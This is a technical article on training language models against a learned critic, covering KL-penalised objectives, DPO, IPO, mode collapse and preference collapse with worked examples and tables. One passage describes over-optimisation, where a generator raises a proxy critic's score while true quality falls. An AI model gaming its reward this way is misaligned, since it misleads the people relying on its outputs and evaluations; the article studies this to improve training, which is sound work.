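# Broadening and mode collapse when a language model is trained against a learned critic

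## How a critic's rankings are used to train a generator

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, such as "learn" or "-ing". The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

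π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

for a prompt x and an output y of m tokens. Generating text means drawing from this distribution, so the same prompt can give a different output each time. The output may be a chat reply, but it may equally be a Python program or a molecule in text notation.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, which changes the probabilities of its outputs. For any one prompt these probabilities add up to one, so raising some means lowering others. When a model, the generator, is trained against a critic, the critic is a second model that scores or ranks the generator's outputs to determine which become more likely. It is used in place of the true objective, which is what people actually care about, such as a reader's judgement, a laboratory measurement or a program's real speed. The literature also calls the critic a reward model,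 a surrogate or a proxy.

### Training the critic

Developers use a critic because the true objective is too expensive to evaluate for every output. Nobody can pay people to read every reply that a chat model produces during training. *Generative Bayesian Optimization* (Oliveira, Steinberg and Bonilla, 2025) describes the usual situation in design work: each evaluation is expensive and noisy, and the designer gets a limited number of rounds with a batch of candidates in each. A critic fitted to past measurements can score untested candidates at almost no expense, but its errors compound with those of the generator trained on it. The paper gives this as a reason for dropping the separate critic and training the generator directly on the measured values.

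Most critics learn from comparisons. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply suggests apologizing politely and proposing a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and leaving the professor to deal with it. A human labeller picks the first reply, and the critic is trained on many thousands of such choices.

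To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e to the power of a score r, this becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Only the difference between two replies' scores affects which one the critic predicts a human will prefer. A reply with a score of 2 is predicted to beat a reply with a score of 1 about 73% of the time, and so is an 11 against a 10. Training the critic minimises the logistic loss, −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), averaged over all the comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this loss step by step as a maximum-likelihood fit. The loss is 0.31 when the critic scores the human's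 choice one point above the other reply. It is 1.31 when the order is reversed, and training then adjusts the critic's parameters to correct the mistake. The loss does not fix the scores of outputs unlike any in the comparisons, and a generator may well start producing such outputs during its own training.

The critic is commonly a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a critic built this way from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in which the added layer takes the model's internal state at the end of the response as input. Some developers instead prompt an existing model to act as judge, without training a critic. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, to grade each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness.

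*Latent Heuristic Search* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) applies the same loss to programs, in order to find better heuristics for problems such as the travelling salesman problem. Running a program on benchmark instances gives its true score, and every pair of programs with different scores becomes a comparison for the critic. The critic ranks programs rather than predicting their scores because raw scores are noisy and change scale between sets of instances, and the search only requires knowing which candidate is better. Ranking also produces more training examples, since 100 tested programs yield up to 4,950 pairs. These pairs overlap, so they provide much less information than 4,950 independent tests would, and Ahmed and colleagues therefore split their data by program when checking the critic. The search follows the critic's gradient through a numerical representation of programs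 and converts the result into a prompt for the language model. The model itself stays frozen, so the paper illustrates only the critic's half of the process.

### One round of training

A round starts by sampling candidates from the current generator. *BEACON* (2025), for example, draws 16 for each prompt, scores them all with a fixed critic, and makes a preference pair from the highest and the lowest. If all 16 scores are equal, it skips the prompt for that round.

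The candidates' coming from the generator itself matters. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of teaching a small chat model to refuse unsafe requests. The model gave low probability to refusals written by people, and training it on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training it on refusals it had written itself, when given a special instruction, had neither effect.

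Next comes the fine-tuning. Its aim is to raise the critic's average score without letting the generator wander too far from where it began. A frozen copy of the original model, the reference policy, marks the starting point ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a generator). The objective to maximise is

average critic score − β × KL(generator ‖ reference policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the generator has moved and the penalty strength β sets the price of moving. The distribution that would maximise this exactly, the target distribution, is a reweighting of the reference policy by the critic's scores.

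Two common ways to pursue the objective are reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Reinforcement learning uses the critic's scores directly and needs no pairs. DPO trains on the pairs with a logistic loss, in which the generator's log-probabilities relative to the reference policy's replace the critic's scores. Li and colleagues used DPO for writing, with an in-house critic to score the sampled responses. They made one pass through over 100,000 pairs, some of them from other sources, at β = 0.1. Repeating the cycle means sampling again from the updated generator, so each round's candidates depend on how earlier rounds changed it.

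*Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral uses a critic to train its small open models. For each training example, the current model writes two replies, and a critic that reads both predicts which one a person would prefer. The loss weights each reply by its predicted chance of winning, so a 55-to-45 prediction changes the generator much less than a 95-to-5 one. Under a separate hand-written rule, any reply that falls into an endless loop loses automatically. Mistral found this method clearly better at matching human preferences than DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

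Molecule generators have a similar anchor. *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes the REINVENT algorithm, which ties the model under training to a prior model by reshaping the reward. Chemists often add a filter that penalises molecules the generator has already produced, which suggests that training tends to produce the same molecules repeatedly.

### What can happen to the distribution

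Suppose a prompt asks for a program that sorts a list, and the generator can produce only eight programs. Programs A, B, C and D are correct and equally good, while E, F, G and H have bugs. The reference policy assigns each of the eight programs a probability of 12.5%.

Entropy, H = −Σ p log p summed over the outputs, measures how spread out a distribution is. The exponential of H is the effective number of outputs. For eight equally likely programs, this number is exactly 8. If one program had a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, it would be 1.18, even though four programs remain possible.

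The KL divergence from the generator π to the reference policy π_ref is the sum of π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over all outputs y. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows fastest when the generator gives high probability to outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Moving all the probability from the four buggy programs to the four correct ones doubles the probability of each correct program, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

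| Distribution over the eight programs | Effective number of outputs | KL divergence from the reference policy | Distinct correct programs expected in four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% on each (the reference policy) | 8 | 0 | 1.66 |
| 25% on each of A, B, C, D | 4 | 0.69 | 2.73 |
| 97% on A, 1% on each of B, C, D | 1.18 | 1.91 | 1.12 |
| 97% on E, 1% on each of A, B, C | 1.18 | 1.91 | 0.12 |

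Broadening means that the generator produces more distinct candidates that are good by the true objective from the same number of samples. The even spread over A to D is an example, because four samples now contain 2.73 different correct programs on average, up from 1.66.

Mode collapse means that the generator concentrates on a few outputs, or kinds of output, and stops producing others that are as good. A generator that puts 97% of its probability on A has collapsed in this way. Every sample is correct, but a user who asks four times will nearly always get the same program.

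Over-optimisation is a different failure, in which further training raises the critic's score while the true objective stalls or falls. Suppose programs with thorough comments usually won in the critic's training comparisons, and program E, which is buggy, has the best comments. The critic scores E highest, the generator shifts towards it, and the average score rises while the share of correct programs drops from 50% to 3%. Lambert reproduces a real case from a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their comparisons in half and trained one critic on each half. They trained the generator against one critic and used the other as a check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains in the first critic's score stopped carrying over to the second's. Lambert calls the problem "fundamental and unavoidable" wherever a learned model supplies the reward.

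The generators in the table's last two lines have the same entropy and the same KL divergence, but one is almost always right and the other almost always wrong. Over-optimisation can also happen without concentration. A generator that put 25% probability on each of the four buggy programs would have an effective number of 4, the same as in the good case. Neither entropy nor KL divergence can distinguish these outcomes without some check against the true objective.

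The KL penalty gives some protection against narrowing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) rewrites −KL(π ‖ π_ref) as the entropy of π plus the average of log π_ref over the generator's outputs. Penalising divergence therefore rewards both entropy and outputs that the reference policy already favours. The paper also proves that the best solution leaves some probability on every output the reference policy can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

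The proof is correct, but its conclusion sets too low a standard for a distribution. The generator with 97% on A also leaves some probability on B, C and D, but hardly anyone would ever see those outputs. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) set the more useful standard that all high-scoring outputs should have high probability. They show that common settings of the objective fail to meet it even when the training works perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the penalty as only counteracting collapse, and as needing careful tuning to do so.

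### When a narrower distribution does harm

A fall in entropy is weak evidence of collapse. For example, going from the reference policy to an even spread over A to D halves the effective number of outputs but removes only bugs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that standard preference training often reduces the diversity of outputs considerably while raising the reward, but how bad that is depends on which outputs are lost.

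Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, using 108 open-ended programming tasks and 32 programs per task from each model. They counted a program as valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input, and two programs as different if their outputs differed. On measures that ignore quality, preference-tuned models often looked less diverse than models trained only to imitate example answers. The preference-tuned models also repeated themselves more among their valid programs, but they produced enough additional valid programs to end up with more distinct ones. A program could count as valid without doing anything useful, so a stricter test of quality might change this result.

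Even real concentration on a few good outputs can be harmless. Someone who wants one correct answer to a factual question loses nothing if the generator gives that same answer every time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trained models to give sets of plausible answers to medical and other questions, and recovered correct alternatives that ordinary training missed. Training for a single answer still made the top answer more accurate.

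The problem arises when a task calls for several good outputs. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, many tasks have numerous solutions of comparable quality, and the goal is to represent them all. Examples include brainstorming story premises and scientific work, where GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a spread of outputs reflects real uncertainty between competing hypotheses.

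Concentration also does harm when the search has to continue, because new preference pairs come from the generator's own samples. If the generator has stopped producing some kind of program, the critic cannot rank programs of that kind. In the extreme case, all 16 candidates for a prompt are identical. A critic that scores each candidate on its own then gives them all the same score, and under the rule in *BEACON* the prompt contributes nothing to that round.

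The critic may also be wrong. If a chemist can synthesise only ten molecules and the generator produces ten near-copies of the critic's top choice, one error in the critic can make all ten fail. Ten different molecules with slightly lower scores would probably not all fail for the same reason, and measuring them would show where the critic was wrong.

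## The distribution that the objective aims at

The distribution that best trades off the critic's average score against the KL penalty has an exact formula, which we can write down before training begins. This distribution can be narrow, in which case better training brings the generator closer to collapse.

### Solving the objective

Take a single prompt, and let r(y) be the critic's score for output y. With π for the generator and π_ref for the reference policy, as before, writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into one sum over all outputs:

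J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y) ].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the three terms fit into a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it, and the result is the target distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

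J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The generator cannot change the first term, because Z depends only on the reference policy, the scores and β. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective has exactly one maximum, at π = π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and concludes from it that a generator that cannot represent π* exactly does best by getting as close to it as it can, as measured by KL(π ‖ π*).

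Adding the same constant to every score leaves the target unchanged, because dividing by Z cancels the constant. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the critic's scores.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the critic, and the target distribution is the posterior. β then sets how heavily the evidence counts. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises every factor to the tenth power, as if ten independent critics had all returned the same scores.

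Without a penalty, the best generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this happens even if the critic captures human preferences perfectly. They credit the penalty with preventing that collapse and preserving the original model's fluency and diversity, but whether it does so depends on β and the scores.

### The odds between two outputs

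Dividing the target probability of one output by that of another removes Z. Taking logarithms then gives

log[π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

The odds between two outputs therefore depend only on those outputs and β. GX-Chen and colleagues use this equation to explain why many training runs lose diversity.

If the reference policy produces two outputs equally often, their relative probability in the target distribution depends only on β and the gap between their scores, and it grows exponentially with that gap. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a gap of 0.1 makes the better-scoring output e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same gap corresponds to a prediction that people will choose the better-scoring output 52.5% of the time. A slight predicted preference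 therefore almost eliminates the other output. At β = 0.1, the same gap makes the better-scoring output only 2.7 times as likely.

If two outputs have equal scores, the second term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes quicksort fifteen times as often as merge sort, and the critic scores them equally. The target distribution then also favours quicksort fifteen to one. Lowering β does not change this ratio, though both can still gain probability at the expense of programs that score worse.

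Dymetman works out the extreme case, in which an automatic checker scores every correct output 1 and every wrong output 0. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct outputs. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is the closest to the reference policy. Weighting the scores heavily therefore removes errors without changing the relative probabilities of the correct outputs, so the result is as broad or narrow as the reference policy already was over those outputs.

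Most pairs of outputs differ in both respects. A less familiar output with a higher score overtakes a more familiar one when β drops below

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)).

In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, output 1 scores 0.75 and has a reference log-probability of −4.05, while output 2 scores 1.0 and has a log-probability of −5.95. Output 1 is almost seven times as likely at the start. The two become equally likely at β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.132. In the accompanying simulation, the solution gives more probability to output 1 at β = 0.15 and to output 2 at β = 0.10.

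Neither output is more than twice as likely as the other only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. At β = 0.01, output 2 is about ten billion times as likely as output 1. Balancing many good outputs is harder, because each pair balances at its own value of β and no single value works for all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the scores instead of β.

In the published version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write that common settings of the objective "tend to specify" targets concentrated on a single high-scoring region. Other settings have broad targets, so the title is stronger than the mathematics supports.

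### Broadening and collapse from the same critic

Suppose a generator can produce only four candidates, A, B, C and D, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The critic scores them 0, 1, 1 and 1.2. Suppose also that A is bad by the true objective and the other three are equally good, so D's extra 0.2 is a quirk of the critic. For β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by 1, 2.718, 2.718 and 3.320 gives 0.600, 0.680, 0.272 and 0.166. These add up to Z = 1.717, and dividing by Z gives the second row of the table.

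| β | A | B | C | D | Effective number of outputs | Average critic score | Distinct good candidates expected in four samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2.81 | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 34.9% | 39.6% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 3.50 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 34.7% | 13.9% | 51.3% | 2.68 | 1.10 | 2.21 |
| 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 99.97% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

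At β = 1 the target is broader than the reference policy on both measures, because 25 percentage points of probability have moved from A to the three good candidates. The effective number peaks at about 3.56, near β = 0.7, and then falls as β gets smaller.

At β = 0.1, four samples contain 2.21 different good candidates on average, the most of any row. The effective number is lower than at the start, which could be mistaken for early collapse, but it fell mainly because the unwanted candidate A disappeared. At β = 0.02, the generator produces only D, and four samples contain fewer distinct good candidates than four samples from the untrained model. The average critic score rises all the way down the table, so choosing by score alone would select the last row.

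B stays 2.5 times as likely as C in every row because the two have equal scores. D starts as the rarest candidate, but as β falls it overtakes C at β = 0.29 and B at β = 0.12.

At small β, the objective favors complete concentration because the penalty for it is bounded. A generator that always produces D has a KL divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0, which is the most that concentrating on D can produce. At β = 0.02, the penalty is therefore only 0.06, and the objective value is 1.20 − 0.06 = 1.14. Spreading over B, C and D in their reference proportions has a smaller penalty, about 0.02, but the average score is only 1.03, so the objective value is 1.01. At β = 0.1, the spread has the higher value, 0.93 compared with 0.90 for D alone.

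The collapse in the last row depends entirely on D's lead of 0.2. If the critic had scored D at 1, like B and C, the target at very small β would be 62.5% B, 25% C and 12.5% D, with 2.08 distinct good candidates in four samples. A checker that marks outputs right or wrong routinely produces such ties. A learned critic outputs a real number, so it will almost never give two different texts the same score, and at a small enough β any lead in score puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring text.

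### Outputs that the reference policy never produces

If the reference policy gives an output zero probability, so does the target, because multiplying zero by a factor based on the score still gives zero. The penalty also excludes such an output, since giving it any positive probability makes the KL divergence infinite. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this target can include such outputs if they score higher than everything the reference policy can produce.

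A language model almost never gives an output a probability of exactly zero. The function that converts its internal values into token probabilities always returns positive numbers, so even nonsense has a tiny probability unless a developer blocks it. Most outputs that a model seems never to produce are just very rare, and how common the target makes them depends on their scores and on β. Suppose an output has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and scores one point higher than all the others. At β = 0.1, the target raises its probability by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is still too low for anyone to see the output in practice. At β = 0.02, the factor before normalization is about 5 × 10²¹, so the target puts nearly all its probability on this output.

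A real training run would be very unlikely to reach this target. The formula for the target includes scores for outputs that the generator never samples, but in training the critic scores only the sampled ones. A run that draws 16 candidates per prompt has almost no chance of drawing this output.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes between exact support, meaning every output with a probability above zero, and the outputs that would appear in a limited number of samples. Training can raise a correct answer's probability from negligible to high enough that it appears in samples, without changing the exact support. This can presumably happen even to answers that the generator has never sampled, because outputs share the model's parameters and reinforcing one raises the probability of similar ones. The reference policy therefore strictly rules out only outputs with a probability of exactly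 zero, while very rare outputs are possible but hard to find.

### Why the penalty does not rule out collapse

The formula also explains the guarantee in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that every output keeps some probability, because a positive reference probability times an exponential is always positive. That probability can still be tiny, such as about 10⁻²⁵ for A in the last row of the table.

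The guarantee is weak at the paper's own settings. The generator earns a payoff of 1, 0 or −1 for each output, and its objective includes a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each with a weight of 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the target for this combination. The entropy bonus flattens the reference policy, and the sum of the two weights, 0.02, replaces β in the exponential. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy and their expected payoffs differ by 1, the target odds in favour of the higher-payoff output are e⁵⁰ to 1, or about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. The paper itself notes that the solution concentrates on the highest payoffs as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

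Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that a penalty of fixed strength does not in general prevent concentration. They group outputs into strategies, which are sets of outputs that training tends to strengthen or weaken together, such as solutions that use the same mathematical method. For any ε > 0, the optimum puts at least 1 − ε of its probability on the best strategy once the gap in reward between that strategy and the runner-up, divided by β, passes a finite threshold. This holds even if the reference policy gives every strategy some probability.

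For the KL penalty, one can read a sufficient threshold off the target formula. If the leading strategy has reference probability p, a lead of

β × [ log((1 − ε)/ε) + log((1 − p)/p) ]

is enough. In the four-candidate example, any β below 0.031 guarantees D at least 97%. The theorem applies only where one strategy leads, so strategies that tie keep their reference proportions. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen and Phi models on problems with checkable answers, and accuracy eventually dropped abruptly in runs with a KL penalty as well as in runs without one.

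A strong enough penalty preserves variety, but it may also preserve mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests six values of β between 0.001 and 0.3 on a small Qwen model. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check replaces the critic.) On a task called PantryPlan, the diversity score was 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training at β = 0.3, and at least one of eight samples was correct on 82.5% of problems. On another task, MathIR, the same β produced at least one correct sample on only 20.7% of problems. Another method, which keeps showing the model correct solutions it has already found, reached 81.6% on MathIR, but with a lower diversity score.

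Dymetman's analysis suggests a reason for the difference. With scores of 0 and 1, the target multiplies the odds of a correct output by e^(1/β), which is about 28 at β = 0.3. If the reference policy is right half the time, the target is right 97% of the time, but if the reference policy is right 1% of the time, the target is right only 22% of the time. The same β can therefore suit one task and be far too large for another. Under Dymetman's formula, a target that is right 90% of the time requires a β of about 0.455 if the reference policy starts at 50%, and about 0.228 if it starts at 10%. Dymetman recommends choosing the desired share of correct outputs and calculating β from it, which requires an estimate of how often the reference policy is right.

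A generator may be unable to represent a broad target. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. Of the 27 possible sequences, nine count as correct because their first and last tokens match. The generator chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot directly match the last token to the first. At very small β, the ideal target spreads over all nine correct sequences, with an effective number of about 7. The generator cannot produce that spread, but it can be correct nearly every time by repeating a single token. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them.

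The same generator could have covered the nine sequences more evenly, but with much lower accuracy. The version that best covered the target by one standard measure was right only about 39% of the time. Dymetman also tried a richer generator that could represent the target exactly, but it still collapsed at small β when gradient ascent started from the reference policy. Collapse can therefore occur even when the target is broad and the model can represent it.

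### When the reference policy overrides people's preferences

Many prompts have no single right answer, and a fair generator might then give each reply in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that the KL penalty prevents this even if the critic represents people's preferences exactly. One of their prompts asks for a drink suggestion, and coffee and tea are two possible replies. At β = 1, the target gives each reply a share proportional to the reference policy's share multiplied by the share of people who prefer that reply.

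Suppose 60% of people prefer tea, and the reference policy suggests coffee 90% of the time. The products are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for coffee and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for tea, so the target suggests coffee 86% of the time, even though most people prefer tea. If the reference policy suggested tea 99% of the time instead, the target would suggest coffee only 0.7% of the time, even though 40% of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, where the reference policy gives one of the two replies practically all the probability, so the critic's score for the other no longer matters.

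A small β can remove almost all the probability from the reply a minority prefers, even if the reference policy gives the competing replies equal probability. When 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other, the target at β = 1 matches that split. The majority's reply gets 60% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference policies are by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing their probabilities. One response very often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the critic's preferences between the two were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

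That explanation also weakens the evidence about opinions. The experiment compares two exact texts, but a model can recommend coffee in thousands of wordings. One long recommendation of coffee may be a million times less likely than one short recommendation of tea, even if the model recommends coffee half the time. The experiment shows extreme ratios between particular responses, but it does not establish how often whole viewpoints disappear.

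The correction that Xiao and colleagues propose is to aim directly at the distribution that the critic's scores imply:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), with the sum running over all possible responses y′.

They call this preference matching. To find a training objective with this solution, they add an unknown function R(π(y)) to the score and solve for R. It must satisfy the differential equation πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0, whose solutions are R = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants do not affect the optimum, so the objective reduces to the average score plus the generator's entropy, with an entropy weight of exactly one. This is the ordinary objective with β = 1 and a reference policy that assigns every possible text equal probability. For the four candidates above, the result would be 10% A, 28% each for B and C, and 34% D, with an effective number of about 3.7.

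The plain version failed on real text. OPT-1.3B wrote unnatural sentences, and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is from token to token, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. The vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings, nearly all of them gibberish. An entropy bonus rewards spreading over these strings, and a critic that has never seen gibberish may not score it low enough to offset the bonus. Removing the reference policy eliminated the bias, but it also removed the constraint that had kept the text readable.

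Xiao and colleagues therefore partly restored the role of the reference policy. Their conditional version applies preference matching only to responses whose reference probability is above a threshold, and applies the usual KL penalty to the rest. They measured the distance between each trained model's preferences over pairs of responses and the critic's, where zero is a perfect match. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the distance fell from 2.23 under the ordinary penalty to 1.57 with a threshold of 0.3. On OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. In the Llama comparison, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the text did not become more varied even though the model matched the critic's preferences more closely.

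## How training on ranked pairs moves probability

Computing the target distribution exactly would require scoring every possible output, because the normalising constant Z is a sum over all of them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids Z by using only differences between two outputs. With enough pairs, labelled in the right way, training on those differences leads to the same target. Real training sets contain few pairs and crude labels, so a run can end far from the target even when the loss is very low.

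### Deriving the loss

Taking the logarithm of π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z and solving for the critic's score gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β log[π*(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π*(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] ),

where y_w is the preferred output, or winner, and y_l the rejected one, or loser. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the generator π in place of π* and fit it to labelled pairs by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a critic. If m stands for the margin,

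m = β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)],

then the DPO loss is −log σ(m), averaged over the pairs. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) plays the part of a score, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

Training starts with the generator equal to the reference policy, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The margin measures change from that starting point, so it can be positive while the loser is still more likely than the winner. Suppose the reference policy produces the loser 100 times as often as the winner. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.3 means that training has multiplied the winner's odds against the loser by e³, or about 20, so the generator still produces the loser about five times as often.

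### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(−m) [ ∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l) ].

Gradient descent steps opposite to the gradient, so it raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The factor σ(−m) is the probability of the wrong order under the generator's implied scores. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues report that the generator can degenerate without this factor.

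The push weakens slowly compared with how much the probabilities change. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has grown by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, but the push still has almost a quarter of its original strength.

### What a ranking leaves out

In the earlier example with four candidates, the critic scored D at 1.2, B at 1 and A at 0. If the higher score always wins, training treats "D beats B" and "B beats A" the same way, although the second gap is five times the first. DPO-style losses use the sign of the score difference and discard its size, which Oliveira and colleagues list as a drawback in design problems.

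Hard labels also leave training without an end point. When y_w wins every time, the loss has no minimum. It falls from 0.69 at m = 0 to 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.00005 at m = 10. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that, at the optimum, an output that always loses to another gets probability zero, whatever the penalty strength β. β still affects how far the model moves in a run of a given length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models at seven values of β and found a clear relation between β and the KL divergence at the end of training. But with hard labels, the divergence also depends on when the developer stops training.

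The alternative is to sample the labels. Zeng and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as a noisy judge, who adds independent random noise (from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution) to each score and picks the higher total. An output that leads by Δr then wins with probability p = σ(Δr), and the average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

Its derivative is σ(m) − p, which is zero exactly when m = Δr, the margin of the target distribution. D beats B in 55% of sampled comparisons, so at β = 0.1 the loss is lowest when D's odds against B have grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4, as the formula for the target requires. With hard labels and the same β, D's odds keep growing as long as training continues. Hard labels can therefore drive the generator towards D alone, even when the exact target for that critic and β spreads over B, C and D.

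Sampling also has a weakness, because developers often label each pair only once. Azar and colleagues give the example of an output that people truly prefer 80% of the time. Three labels have a 51% chance of all favouring it, and a single label always favours one output entirely. Sampled labels therefore help only if each pair gets many of them, or if the generator's shared parameters average over many similar pairs. Weighting both outputs by the critic's predicted chance of winning, as Mistral did for Ministral 3, removes the sampling noise.

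Azar and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because developers regularise the critic, which keeps its scores finite. A developer who converts such a critic's scores into hard rankings loses that protection.

Measurement errors complicate the picture. Oliveira and colleagues consider a laboratory value noisy enough to reverse a pair's order with probability q, and adopt a corrected loss,

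[ (1 − q) × loss(label as given) − q × loss(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2q),

whose average equals the loss on error-free labels. The correction solves the problem of bias, but not that of the missing end point. With 10% of labels reversed, the plain DPO loss happens to have a minimum at m = log 9, or about 2.2, because the errors act like sampled disagreement. The corrected loss has none. On a single pair it even falls below zero as the margin grows, and its push never fades away completely.

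### A fixed margin

Azar and colleagues' own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss by a squared distance from a fixed goal:

( log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2τ) )².

Here τ plays the role of β, and the loss now rises when the log-ratio overshoots its target as well as when it falls short. If a pair's labels all agree, the optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of the winner over the loser by e^(1/(2τ)). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the target as the reference policy's log-ratio plus the constant 1/(2τ), so a loser that the reference policy favors strongly enough remains more probable than the winner.

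*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the matching target as π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ), after normalising, where w(y) is the chance that y beats an output drawn at random from a comparison distribution. Unlike the critic's scores, w is bounded between 0 and 1, so the odds between two outputs can change by at most a factor of e^(1/τ).

The table gives the factor by which the optimum multiplies the winner's odds for each pair considered separately, with β and τ both set to 0.1.

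| Loss and labels | Critic's gap 0.2 (D over B) | Critic's gap 1.0 (B over A) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, sampled labels | 7.4 | 22,026 |
| DPO, higher score always wins | no limit | no limit |
| IPO, sampled labels | 1.6 | 10 |
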